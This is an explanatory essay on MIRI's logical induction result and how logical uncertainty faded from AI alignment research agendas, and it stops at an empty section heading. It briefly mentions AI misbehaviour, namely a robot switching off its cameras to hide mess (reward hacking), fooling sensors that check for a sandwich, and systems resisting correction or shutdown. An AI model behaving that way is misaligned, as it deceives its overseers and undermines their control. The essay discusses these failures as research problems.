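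Corfield also gave an example of a mathematical discovery that ordinary probability theory seems to handle without difficulty. Someone is 50% sure of a formula they have worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend then points out that, when the height is zero, the formula correctly gives the area of a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. If there was also a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway, the total chance of passing was 60%, so Bayes' rule raises the person's confidence to 50/60, or about 83%.

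The physicist Matt Leifer argued in a comment on Aaronson's post that nobody needs a new theory, because logical omniscience was never a real problem. The standard argument for logical omniscience is that a rational person should refuse any bet that is sure to lose. Leifer would have the person refuse only bets they *believe* are sure to lose. A mathematician may then bet on the Riemann hypothesis at any odds, even if it follows from the axioms, because the mathematician isn't certain that it does.

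Leifer accepted that this would weaken the usual rules of probability. The probability of "A or B" would equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B only if the person believed that A and B could not both be true. He thought this was right, and gave the example of someone betting on the colour of the next car to come round the corner, who assumes that it can't be both red and green until a red car with green racing stripes appears. Leifer thought logical induction merely described one set of beliefs that would lead a person to reason inductively about mathematics, and did not show that everyone ought to have them.

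Benson-Tilsen agreed with much of this, including that reasoners should use probabilities between 0 and 1 for facts that their beliefs already settle. But he objected that Leifer's rule is too lenient. It penalises people only for contradicting what they already know, so it gives them no reason to find out more. The philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed something similar in 1967, and Ellery Eells had pointed out this weakness.

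Leifer's rule does not require a reasoner to learn from proofs. A reasoner could see thousands of claims proved about the output of the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and still give each new claim a probability of 50%. It would satisfy the rule, because it never accepts a bet that it believes is sure to lose, but the patient trader would exploit it. Corfield's calculation has a similar gap, because the 10% does not come from Bayes' rule. Benson-Tilsen added that mathematics provides an objective standard for such guesses, because some statements are provable and others refutable whatever anyone believes. He conceded that logical induction did not seem particularly Bayesian, and said that researchers were still looking for a philosophically cleaner way to understand it.

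Leifer's argument shows that a philosopher can give up logical omniscience without a 130-page paper, but someone designing a reasoner still has to decide which probabilities it should assign instead. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compared four older ways for theories of knowledge to avoid the assumption. Their verdict seems fairer than Leifer's. They concluded that the assumption is a problem in many applications but not all, and that the best remedy depends on the application.

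### Dewey's odds and a second grant

In 2017 Dewey set out his own view of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of its agenda that included logical uncertainty. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about building advanced AI without some description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply this description, and he put rough numbers on his doubts:

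- He gave about a 25% chance that the research would apply to advanced AI systems.
- Because few AI researchers supported it, he lowered this to about 20% for the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned systems, if it matured and little other alignment research took place.
- He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising. Taking this into account, he put the chance that MIRI's research would be very helpful at around 10%, and said this was the figure that mattered for funding decisions.

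Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. This counts against Soares's hope that logical induction would lead to practical methods, as he believed Solomonoff's theory had. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI, an extension of Solomonoff's theory to choosing actions, was a useful source of inspiration. Dewey thought logical uncertainty might plausibly play a similar role, but he considered this a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

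He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He accepted that making such systems reliable might require logical uncertainty, but thought this unlikely. One reader replied that this alternative might look better only because fewer people had tried to criticise it. Soares compared the early design of an AI system to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice seemed minor, but it still causes security flaws decades later.

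Dewey did not treat the lack of supporters as conclusive. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication and social dynamics. But he had no comparable reason to think AI researchers were overlooking good work on logical uncertainty. He wasn't sure how many supporters would change his mind, and said it would depend largely on who they were.

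Later that year, Open Philanthropy found a machine learning researcher who had written a very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but said they were interested in AI safety and that the machine learning community generally considered them outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical research. Largely because of this review, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an unusually strong endorsement, because it had by then made several other large grants in the field.

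Despite making the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions and arguments, on balance, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more convinced of a weaker claim, that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit. Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant on the strength of one review, and said that MIRI's record and distinctive outlook had also counted.

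### How much one anonymous review can carry

Dunja, a commenter in an online discussion of the grant, found this process disturbing. The grant was more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council, one of the most prestigious awards for researchers in Europe, yet Open Philanthropy had justified it in a few paragraphs. When Dunja asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. Dunja argued that a panel should have compared competing proposals, and also complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published *Logical Induction* in the two years since it appeared online, and that MIRI's publication list showed no journal articles or papers at prestigious AI conferences since 2015.

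The complaint about publication is only partly right. In July 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues presented a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a peer-reviewed conference on reasoning about knowledge. The claim about AI conferences was mistaken. The paper that Open Philanthropy left out of its review had two MIRI researchers among its authors and appeared in 2016 at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-established conference.

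The conference version leaves out every proof to save space and refers readers to the long paper. Its referees could judge whether the problem was interesting and the claims were new, but acceptance doesn't show that anyone checked the full proofs line by line. The complaint about secrecy is also justified, because nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell whether the anonymous reviewer admired the mathematics, expected it to make AI safer, or both.

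There is little outside opinion on the quality of logical induction. Dewey and Christiano reviewed the result before it was written up, and their reviews are private. The most favourable assessment is anonymous, and its reasoning is undisclosed. The rest comes from conference referees and a few people writing online, one of whom had links to MIRI. These assessments show that some capable people took the result seriously, but not that experts considered the problem solved.

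The doubts about relevance have a firmer basis, because the advisers and Dewey gave reasons that anyone can check and that do not depend on how good the theorems are. Before logical induction was public, the advisers had agreed that the work was unlikely to help in a world of deep learning, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical after an expert it trusted had praised the result. Most of these outsiders had never thought that solving logical uncertainty would make much difference, so they did not lose interest because someone had solved it.

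## How MIRI's own researchers judged the result

MIRI's researchers rated logical induction more highly than most outsiders did, but they did not claim it had solved an alignment problem. In MIRI's announcement of September 2016, Soares, one of the paper's five authors, wrote that the criterion might capture "some of what we mean by 'good reasoning'" when a reasoner can't work out every consequence of its beliefs. He saw "a good chance" that the framework would open up new lines of study in decision theory, game theory and how programs reason about themselves. He was more careful about alignment, writing that he was "cautiously optimistic" about a better understanding of counterfactuals and other problems related to alignment.

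Two of his co-authors sounded more confident. Andrew Critch presented the work at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that year and described it in his talk's title as progress in AI alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen called the framework "a large step forward" in an online comment. He wrote that researchers could now describe agents that use logical inductors to model the world and that, in some cases, learn sensible beliefs about their own actions, other agents' actions and the effects of both. But by 2017 Garrabrant had pointed out that the obvious way to make decisions with an inductor fails, so these early models did not provide the theory of counterfactuals that Soares had wanted.

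### What Soares learned from it

In a public online Q&A in October 2016, Soares explained why the result had not changed his strategy much. He said it "isn't that big a result". He considered it mathematically exciting and thought it answered several old philosophical questions, but he saw it as only one step, "not terribly useful in isolation" and not a tool for aligning AI systems.

Soares valued logical induction mainly as evidence about MIRI itself. It made him more confident in the mathematical intuitions of MIRI's researchers and in their way of approaching big, vague problems. In 2015 he had named visible progress on logical uncertainty and four other problems as a key sign of whether MIRI was succeeding. In February 2016 he had said he would lose confidence in the approach if five years went by without results of this calibre, which had seemed a real possibility in 2015.

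His reactions are consistent, even though failure would have shaken him and success changed so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he was 70% sure of MIRI's approach and saw a 30% chance of getting no such result, which would have cut his confidence to 40%. Then success had to raise his confidence to about 83%, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 83% is about 70%. Although that is a real gain, someone who was already acting on 70% confidence has little reason to change plans.

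A strong theorem about logical uncertainty shows that MIRI could turn a vague question into mathematics and answer it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had mainly doubted that the answer would make an AI system safer, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Five out of five

MIRI also forecast and graded its own progress each year. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists the scores Soares and Garrabrant gave for 2015 to 2017, along with Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018. The scale runs from 1 ("limited" progress) through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). In the table, the number in brackets is the score MIRI had expected. Naturalized induction, which shares a row with logical uncertainty, is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of.

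| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 |

The scores depend mainly on how important the best results of the year were, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. They include work MIRI had not yet written up, but not work it expected to keep private for the time being. A 5 therefore means that somebody found something important that year, but an area could score 5 several years running and still be far from a solution.

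Nobody outside MIRI checked these grades, and Garrabrant helped grade an area that included his own best-known result. Still, the graders were willing to give themselves low marks. MIRI also volunteered that its new categories for 2018, which put most of the last three rows under one heading, made its forecasts look better than they were. In 2016 it expected too little from Vingean reflection and too much from error tolerance and value specification, and these errors partly cancelled when it combined the areas.

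The forecast of 3 for 2018 suggests that MIRI did not consider logical uncertainty finished. Garrabrant made the forecast for a broader category that included logical uncertainty, and he expected modest progress there to continue, though less than in the two best years. MIRI's list of recent work in that category included Eisenstat's prior that resists trolling.

Decision theory scored 3 every year. Soares had hoped in September 2016 that logical induction would open up the subject. The scores showed no such effect yet, but little more than a year is a short time to judge.

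Error tolerance and value specification had the lowest scores. Value specification, the problem of telling a system what people want it to do, scored 1 and 2 in the two years when logical uncertainty scored 5. This is some evidence that progress on reasoning did not quickly lead to progress on the parts of the agenda closest to human goals. But MIRI intended its forecasts partly as a guide to where its researchers would spend their time, and it had forecast only 1 for value specification in 2015 and 2017. The low scores may therefore reflect how few people worked on the problem as well as how hard it was.

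### Progress as deconfusion

By November 2018, MIRI was using the word "deconfusion" for what it thought logical induction had achieved. In an update that several MIRI staff helped write, Nate Soares (2018) explained that deconfusion was the aim of research like this. He meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may accept that 8 plus infinity is infinity, then wonder why subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts that ordinary students can now learn.

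Soares thought logical induction had done something similar on a smaller scale. A few years earlier, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. He was excited about that change rather than about any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. He thought logical inductors gave "an interesting hint" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics, but "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works. Machine learning researchers were not using the theory, and he wrote that they were not supposed to.

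This claim is more modest than his 2016 hope for new ensemble methods, but it is consistent with what he had told Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

Soares thought that being less confused would make AI safer. He pointed out that people can build a powerful AI system without clear concepts, just as evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, with no understanding involved. Evolution selected genes for how well they spread, but it produced people who want things like ice cream and use birth control. He feared that developers would repeat this with machine learning and get a highly capable system with different goals from the ones they had trained it for. To avoid that, he thought they would need precise ideas of what it means for a system to optimise something and how to aim it, and he admitted that he was still confused about both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had made the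 same argument with a story about people trying to land on the Moon before anyone understood calculus or Newton's mechanics.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, said in a passage Soares quoted that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion. Its researchers had been thrilled by logical induction and had gone to "paranoid" lengths to check that publishing it wasn't dangerous, although it contained "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". Given the concept, she thought MIRI was taking "a straight shot" at the critical problem.

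Deconfusion is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can run the algorithm, but it is hard to test. A benchmark can show that an algorithm is faster, but the main evidence that confusion has lifted comes from the people who used to be confused. Soares conceded that people had to recognise this kind of progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He added that such results are hard to publish because the clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated.

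He compared MIRI's research, at best, to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. The comparison is generous to MIRI in one respect, because Faraday's notebooks recorded experiments that other people could repeat whether or not they shared his intuitions. Other people can check the proofs about logical induction, but those proofs only establish properties of inductors. They don't show that understanding inductors helps anyone align an AI.

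### MIRI's response to deep learning

In the same update, two years after the paper, Soares wrote that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in deep learning. Research on embedded agency, which included logical uncertainty, remained a major focus, and MIRI added a second programme in which engineers wrote software to test theoretical ideas.

One aim of the new programme was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as a basis for optimisation. MIRI wanted something that people could understand and align from the start, even if it was slower. Soares thought that a general AI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, however much its developers improved its robustness. He told potential recruits that if logical inductors did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. So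 at this point MIRI saw deep learning as a reason to hurry, not as a sign that it had been asking the wrong questions.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default. One reason was that nobody could predict whether a theoretical insight would help only with safety. Soares gave two contrasting examples:

- *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster.
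- *Probability theory* can't classify pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a classifier while hardly thinking about it. But it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

MIRI would want to share insights from deconfusion as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might speed up dangerous systems if they were more like probability theory. Because of this policy, a lack of new MIRI papers on a topic after 2018 does not show that its researchers had stopped thinking about it.

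### Later judgements

Garrabrant later turned to other questions close to the theory of ideal reasoning. In November and December 2022 he published a series of posts on what he called geometric rationality. In one, he argued that it conflicts with von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the standard account of rational choice as maximising expected utility. He had also worked on embedded agency and on finite factored sets, a mathematical framework.

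In a 2024 note, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, Benson-Tilsen argued that the field had misunderstood a more basic problem, reflective stability, which concerns whether a mind's important properties survive as the mind changes itself. People usually treat this as a question about guarantees, or about ideal agency and decision theory. He argued that any highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves "deep change", meaning change that alters what had seemed fundamental to the mind instead of adding data for hypotheses it already has. Any design that researchers can write down may therefore leave out the part that matters.

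Benson-Tilsen's argument identifies a gap in logical induction, because the self-trust theorem covers only later prices from the same inductor. If he is right, the difficult case is a mind whose later self no longer works by the rules the theorem assumes. He wrote that the older research Yudkowsky had led on decision theory and self-reference had failed, but that the basic problem remained and people still had to address it.

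Benson-Tilsen has since publicised a fundraiser for the Berkeley Genomics Project, which campaigns for human intelligence amplification, or making people more intelligent. He doesn't seem to have changed direction because deep learning won him over. In comments on the AI systems of the mid-2020s, he argued that they learn from data much less efficiently than people do, so their successes gave little evidence that they had the algorithms needed to create really new ideas. He did not regard these systems as a replacement for understanding minds.

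A 2025 online discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) included a more direct argument about the value of logical induction. Landau-Taylor had argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had so far only accelerated it. The participants considered whether researchers could solve alignment if the world's technology stood still for a hundred years.

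One of them counted logical induction as a step forward in understanding logical uncertainty, alongside progress on decision theory and embedded agency, but did not think ten years of such work had put the field on track to have done even a tenth of what was needed. They put their chance of success at perhaps 25% if they had a century and could build the field slowly and shape its culture. A second participant was more hopeful, and noted that twenty years of spending on AI safety probably totalled less than one year's budget for the physics laboratory CERN.

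The discussion then turned to how talented the researchers were. One participant insisted that Garrabrant was a genius and called logical induction, his most famous result, "a genius technical insight", but thought it was worth no more to alignment than "random philosophy". They expected most people to disagree. Another replied that Garrabrant had helped solve problems that people had originally described as critical to alignment, and that complaining afterwards that the solutions don't align an AI "seems like it is moving the goalposts".

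That is a fair defence of Soares, who had said within weeks of the announcement that logical induction was not a tool for aligning anything. It is a less convincing defence of the result's importance, because the person making it agreed that the work did little more than establish better foundations. The two of them disagreed about how much credit foundations deserve before anyone has built on them.

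## When logical uncertainty left the lists of alignment difficulties

Two prominent lists of alignment problems already omitted logical uncertainty in the summer of 2016, before MIRI published logical induction that September, so the result can't explain those omissions. MIRI's own lists still included logical uncertainty at the end of 2018.

The earliest list is the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein made logical uncertainty one of six topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) described five problems that machine learning researchers could study by experiment. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., July 2016) set out eight problems as a second agenda for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute attempted to map the whole field for a conference in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). MIRI's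 research plan followed in March 2018 and *Embedded Agency* that autumn. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

| Date | List | Place of logical uncertainty | Purpose of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | One of six topics | Theoretical problems that researchers could start on at once |
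| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | No item | Problems ready for experiments on machine learning systems |
| July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | No item | Problems in aligning much more capable machine learning systems |
| September 2016 | (MIRI publishes logical induction) | | |
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | An item, with logical induction as another | Map of the field |
| March 2018 | MIRI | An example under "embedded world-models" | Forecasts of MIRI's own progress |
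| Autumn 2018 | *Embedded Agency* | A major open problem under the same heading | Survey of what nobody yet understands |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky | No item | Reasons to expect catastrophe |

### Two lists from before the result

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
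- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras (reward hacking).
- It can't ask the staff about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by what went wrong in the design. In the first two, the designer has given the system the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but takes too much effort to check often. In the last two, the objective is right, but the system has learned from too little data or badly chosen data, or its model is too limited to express the truth. This scheme leaves out a system that has a good objective, good data and an adequate model but goes wrong because it has not had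 time to work out what its beliefs imply.

The closest match to logical uncertainty in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is distributional shift, since Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to detect when they were performing badly. Their example was a speech recogniser that learns from clear recordings and then makes confident mistakes on noisy ones. But the uncertainty in this case comes from unfamiliar data, and the recogniser could not resolve it just by computing for longer.

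"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out logical uncertainty, but not through ignorance. Four of its six authors, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers that year. The paper briefly mentioned MIRI as a group that studied the safety of very advanced AI "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. It also said that arguments about extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. The omission and the advisers' doubts about MIRI's work therefore come from the same people and should not count as two independent verdicts.

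The July list's omission of logical uncertainty is more surprising, because the list came from MIRI. Two of its four authors, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, also co-wrote *Logical Induction*. In May, MIRI (2016) had announced that half its team would spend most of the following year or more on the new agenda. When MIRI released the agenda in July, it promised to announce "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" within weeks.

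Taylor and colleagues left logical uncertainty off their list because it belonged to a separate programme, the design of highly reliable agents, on which they wrote that the 2014 agenda focused heavily. Their own eight problems concerned how to give a system the right goals and how to keep it safe if the goals are slightly wrong. MIRI meant the new agenda to help if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew directly out of existing machine learning. The older agenda made no assumption about when or how advanced AI would arrive. MIRI planned to split its time about equally between the two, and still believed that alignment would be much harder without a basic theory of reasoning and decision-making.

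MIRI also published a chart matching the problems on its two agendas with those of Amodei and colleagues. Three topics from 2014 had no counterpart on either newer list: decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The fourth topic in reliable agent design, realistic world-models, had a rough counterpart. Taylor and colleagues asked how to make a system pursue a goal in the world, such as putting a sandwich in a room, rather than fool the camera and scales that check for the sandwich. That question overlaps with reward hacking.

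The July list also shows what kind of guarantee MIRI wanted for machine learning systems. Taylor and colleagues gave the example "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They considered a method whose 95% predictions come true 95% of the time, and rejected it for cases where a single error could be disastrous. They were more interested in a framework called KWIK learning, short for "Knows What It Knows", which works as follows:

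1. The system keeps every hypothesis that still fits the evidence.
2. It classifies a new case only if all these hypotheses agree on the answer.
3. If they disagree, it asks a person, and the answer eliminates some of them.

Under demanding conditions, such a system makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. One of its hypotheses has to be correct, and efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. KWIK learning deals with classifying data, not with unproved sentences. Still, logical induction falls well short of this standard, because its guarantees hold only in the limit. If the new list had included logical uncertainty, there would have been good reason to call the problem unsolved.

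### Still open in 2017 and 2018

The first of these lists to appear after the logical induction result was the Future of Life Institute's map, compiled by Richard Mallah. He made logical uncertainty the first topic under "Foundations" and wrote that it had received much less attention than it deserved. The map also had entries for decision theory, counterfactuals and Vingean reflection.

Mallah gave logical induction a separate entry, under reasoning with limited resources. He credited it with significant theoretical progress, but added that making it practical would take much more work. He also kept entries for the two technical problems from 2014, "Impossible Possibilities" and "Logical Priors". In light of the result, he noted under "Logical Priors" that the choice of starting probabilities might matter much less in the limit. This is roughly what the impracticality explanation predicts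 for the years just after 2016, when the problem should still be listed, but with a complaint about practicality.

In March 2018 MIRI stopped giving logical uncertainty its own heading in its plans and merged it with naturalized induction in a new category called "naturalized world-models", later "embedded world-models". Logical uncertainty was the first of the category's four central examples. MIRI also kept the heading for decision theory but moved Vingean reflection into "robust delegation", which covers how to build highly capable agents that people can trust to act for them.

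The merger made theoretical sense. Soares and Fallenstein had written in 2014 that an agent reasoning about a world that contains it is necessarily reasoning under logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* explains the connection with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses will do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is much smaller than it, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Her size makes her logically uncertain and also prevents her from using the usual Bayesian method, which starts with a large set of possible worlds and rules some out.

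*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, lists logical uncertainty first among the "major open problems" in embedded world-models. It also lists a decision theory problem that depends on logical uncertainty, which is how to adapt updateless decision theory, a proposed theory of rational choice, to a reasoner that does not update by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant had led the work on logical induction two years earlier and still counted logical uncertainty as open. That is strong evidence against the idea that MIRI moved on because it considered the problem solved.

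### What happened to the problems listed beside it

If logical uncertainty left the lists because work on it had succeeded, the problems from 2014 that were still unsolved should have stayed. The table follows some of them through the same lists, except for the Future of Life Institute's map, which included nearly everything. Corrigibility, which Soares and Fallenstein discussed under tolerance of human error, is the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

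| Problem | 2014 | Mid-2016 lists | 2018 lists | 2022 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Main topic | No item | Under a broader heading | No item |
| Decision theory | Main topic | No item | Main heading | No item |
| Vingean reflection | Main topic | No item | Under a broader heading | No item |
| Naturalized induction | Under "realistic world-models" | No item | Under a broader heading | No item |
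| Corrigibility | Under error tolerance | Part of a broader item | Under a broader heading | Item |
| Specifying values | Main topic | Several items | Under a broader heading | Item |

Logical uncertainty was absent from the lists in the same years as decision theory, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction, three problems that nobody had solved. *Embedded Agency* shows how basic the remaining difficulties in decision theory were with the example of an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent looks for a proof about how much it would get from each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10.

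One would expect it to take the $10, but if it searches for long enough it always takes the $5. Let P be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose there were a proof of P. The agent would find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P would then be true, since the agent gets $5. The second half would be true as well, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
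3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
4. A theorem by Martin Löb states that if a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", it can prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent can't escape this by thinking for longer. Decision theory is unfinished, since researchers are still looking for a theory in which an agent reliably chooses $10 over $5. Yet the lists that omit logical uncertainty also omit decision theory.

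MIRI's progress scores give some support to the success explanation. Corrigibility and the specification of values, the two areas that reached the 2022 list, belonged to the categories in which MIRI had scored itself lowest, so the lists may have lost the problems on which researchers were making progress. The other problems did produce results. In his 2018 update, Nate Soares named functional decision theory and reflective oracles alongside logical induction as examples of MIRI's conceptual progress. He also reported that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He said that a paper would follow, though perhaps not soon.

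But *Embedded Agency* still treated Vingean reflection, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty as open problems that autumn, so partial results did not lead MIRI to stop listing them. Progress can't explain the mid-2016 lists either. Both left out decision theory and Vingean reflection, although MIRI had scored itself only 3 out of 5 on each for 2015.

It is more useful to separate the problems by whether they apply to a trained network as directly as to an ideal reasoner. A developer can ask whether a network resists correction, or whether its training rewarded the wrong thing, without a theory of how it reasons. It is much harder to say what solving naturalized induction would mean for a network that already exists. This evidence suggests that the problems that disappeared from the lists were the ones about how an ideal agent should think, whether or not anyone had made progress on them.

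### Research agendas and lists of dangers

The lists had different purposes, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems for the 2014 agenda partly because researchers could start making progress on them immediately and few people were already working on them. They did not try to rank problems by importance. They left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software meets its specification, mainly because a large community was already studying it, although they called it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. An essential problem could therefore be missing from the agenda, and the inclusion of logical uncertainty does not show that Soares and Fallenstein considered it one of the six greatest obstacles to safe AI.

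Yudkowsky's list gives 43 reasons why he expects attempts at alignment to fail. For example, people have to succeed on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system, and nobody knows what is going on inside large networks. He included corrigibility partly because MIRI had tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people shut it down. Decision theory comes up only as a source of danger, since very capable AIs might cooperate with each other by reasoning about each other's code. Someone could accept the whole 2014 case for studying logical uncertainty and still leave the problem off a list like this, because the lack of a theory for assigning probabilities to unproved claims is a gap in knowledge, and it takes several more steps to argue that this gap would lead to everyone's death.

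The absence of logical uncertainty from the 2022 list is therefore weak evidence about what Yudkowsky thought of the problem. The mid-2016 lists are better evidence because, like the 2014 agenda, they were research agendas. MIRI described the July agenda as a search for topics that "appear tractable today", which was also one of the tests in 2014. The July agenda's starting point fell between those of the 2014 agenda and of Amodei and colleagues. MIRI wrote that the 2014 agenda began with the long-term problems people understood least, since those would probably need the most work and might change how people saw everything else. Amodei and colleagues began with the long-term problems that applied most directly to existing systems, because these were the easiest to connect with work AI researchers were already doing.

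Logical uncertainty was a natural problem to choose under the first approach but a poor one under the second. Two agendas had therefore left it out because of the kinds of systems they addressed, six years before the list, which was not an agenda, appeared.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI did not move steadily towards machine learning after 2016. The four main categories in its March 2018 plan are the topics that *Embedded Agency* later surveyed. One of them, robust delegation, included informed oversight, the July 2016 agenda's problem of training a system so that people can accurately judge what it does. But MIRI expected to list progress on that agenda under "other" if it related more to machine learning than to agent foundations. In November, Soares still called embedded agency a major focus. MIRI's plans for 2018 are strong evidence that deep learning had not yet made logical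 uncertainty seem irrelevant there.

After that, MIRI's policy of keeping most new results private makes it harder to tell what its researchers thought. For example, Soares mentioned a result on tiling agents in passing, without details, so outsiders could not judge how much of Vingean reflection remained unsolved. The policy weakens any argument from silence in the following years, but not the evidence from 2016 to 2018, when MIRI was still publishing its lists.

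MIRI gave clearer reasons in later announcements. In December 2020 it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in its main research programme, begun in 2017, to keep most of its effort there. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That June it announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing.

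MIRI's leaders thought that time was running out, and deep learning had brought the deadline closer. MIRI did not claim that the team had answered its questions or that the questions had been the wrong ones. A theory can be relevant to a danger and still arrive too late to help with it. However, MIRI was explaining a decision about a whole team, not about logical uncertainty in particular, and its leaders may also have lost confidence in the ideas.

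### Was it ever a major item outside MIRI?

The Future of Life Institute's map is the only list in the table from outside MIRI that gave logical uncertainty an item, and it was not independent of MIRI. Mallah wrote that he had borrowed heavily from four documents, two of them from MIRI. The people who gave him feedback included Soares, Demski and three of Soares's co-authors on *Logical Induction*. The map has well over a hundred entries, including standard computer security and the safety of emulated human brains, so an entry shows that Mallah considered a topic relevant but not that he considered it one of the main difficulties.

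Other signs of interest come from the same people. The 2020 agenda ARCHES discussed how to extend logical induction, but Critch was one of its two authors. ARC works on a closely related question, but its founder, Christiano, had followed MIRI's work for years. Someone counting mentions of "logical uncertainty" could also miss ARC's research, because ARC presents it as a way to check trained networks.

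The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues became a standard starting point. Eight years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its cleaning robot and its categories to introduce AI safety. It then turned to a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also covers monitoring AI systems and their effects on society. Neither the 2016 list nor the survey's additions made logical uncertainty a topic, so writers who started from these sources had no need to remove it. For most of the field, it had never been a headline difficulty. MIRI is the one organisation that had put the problem near the top of a list and later stopped working on it, and MIRI gave up the rest of agent foundations at the same time.

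## What trained neural networks show about the problem

Trained neural networks now solve research-level mathematics problems without a built-in logical inductor. This is the best evidence that deep learning made logical uncertainty irrelevant to alignment, but it shows only that training can produce this ability. The networks' estimates of their own chances of success are often badly wrong. Even if those estimates were accurate, designers might still need a theory to predict what the networks will do.

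### From about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

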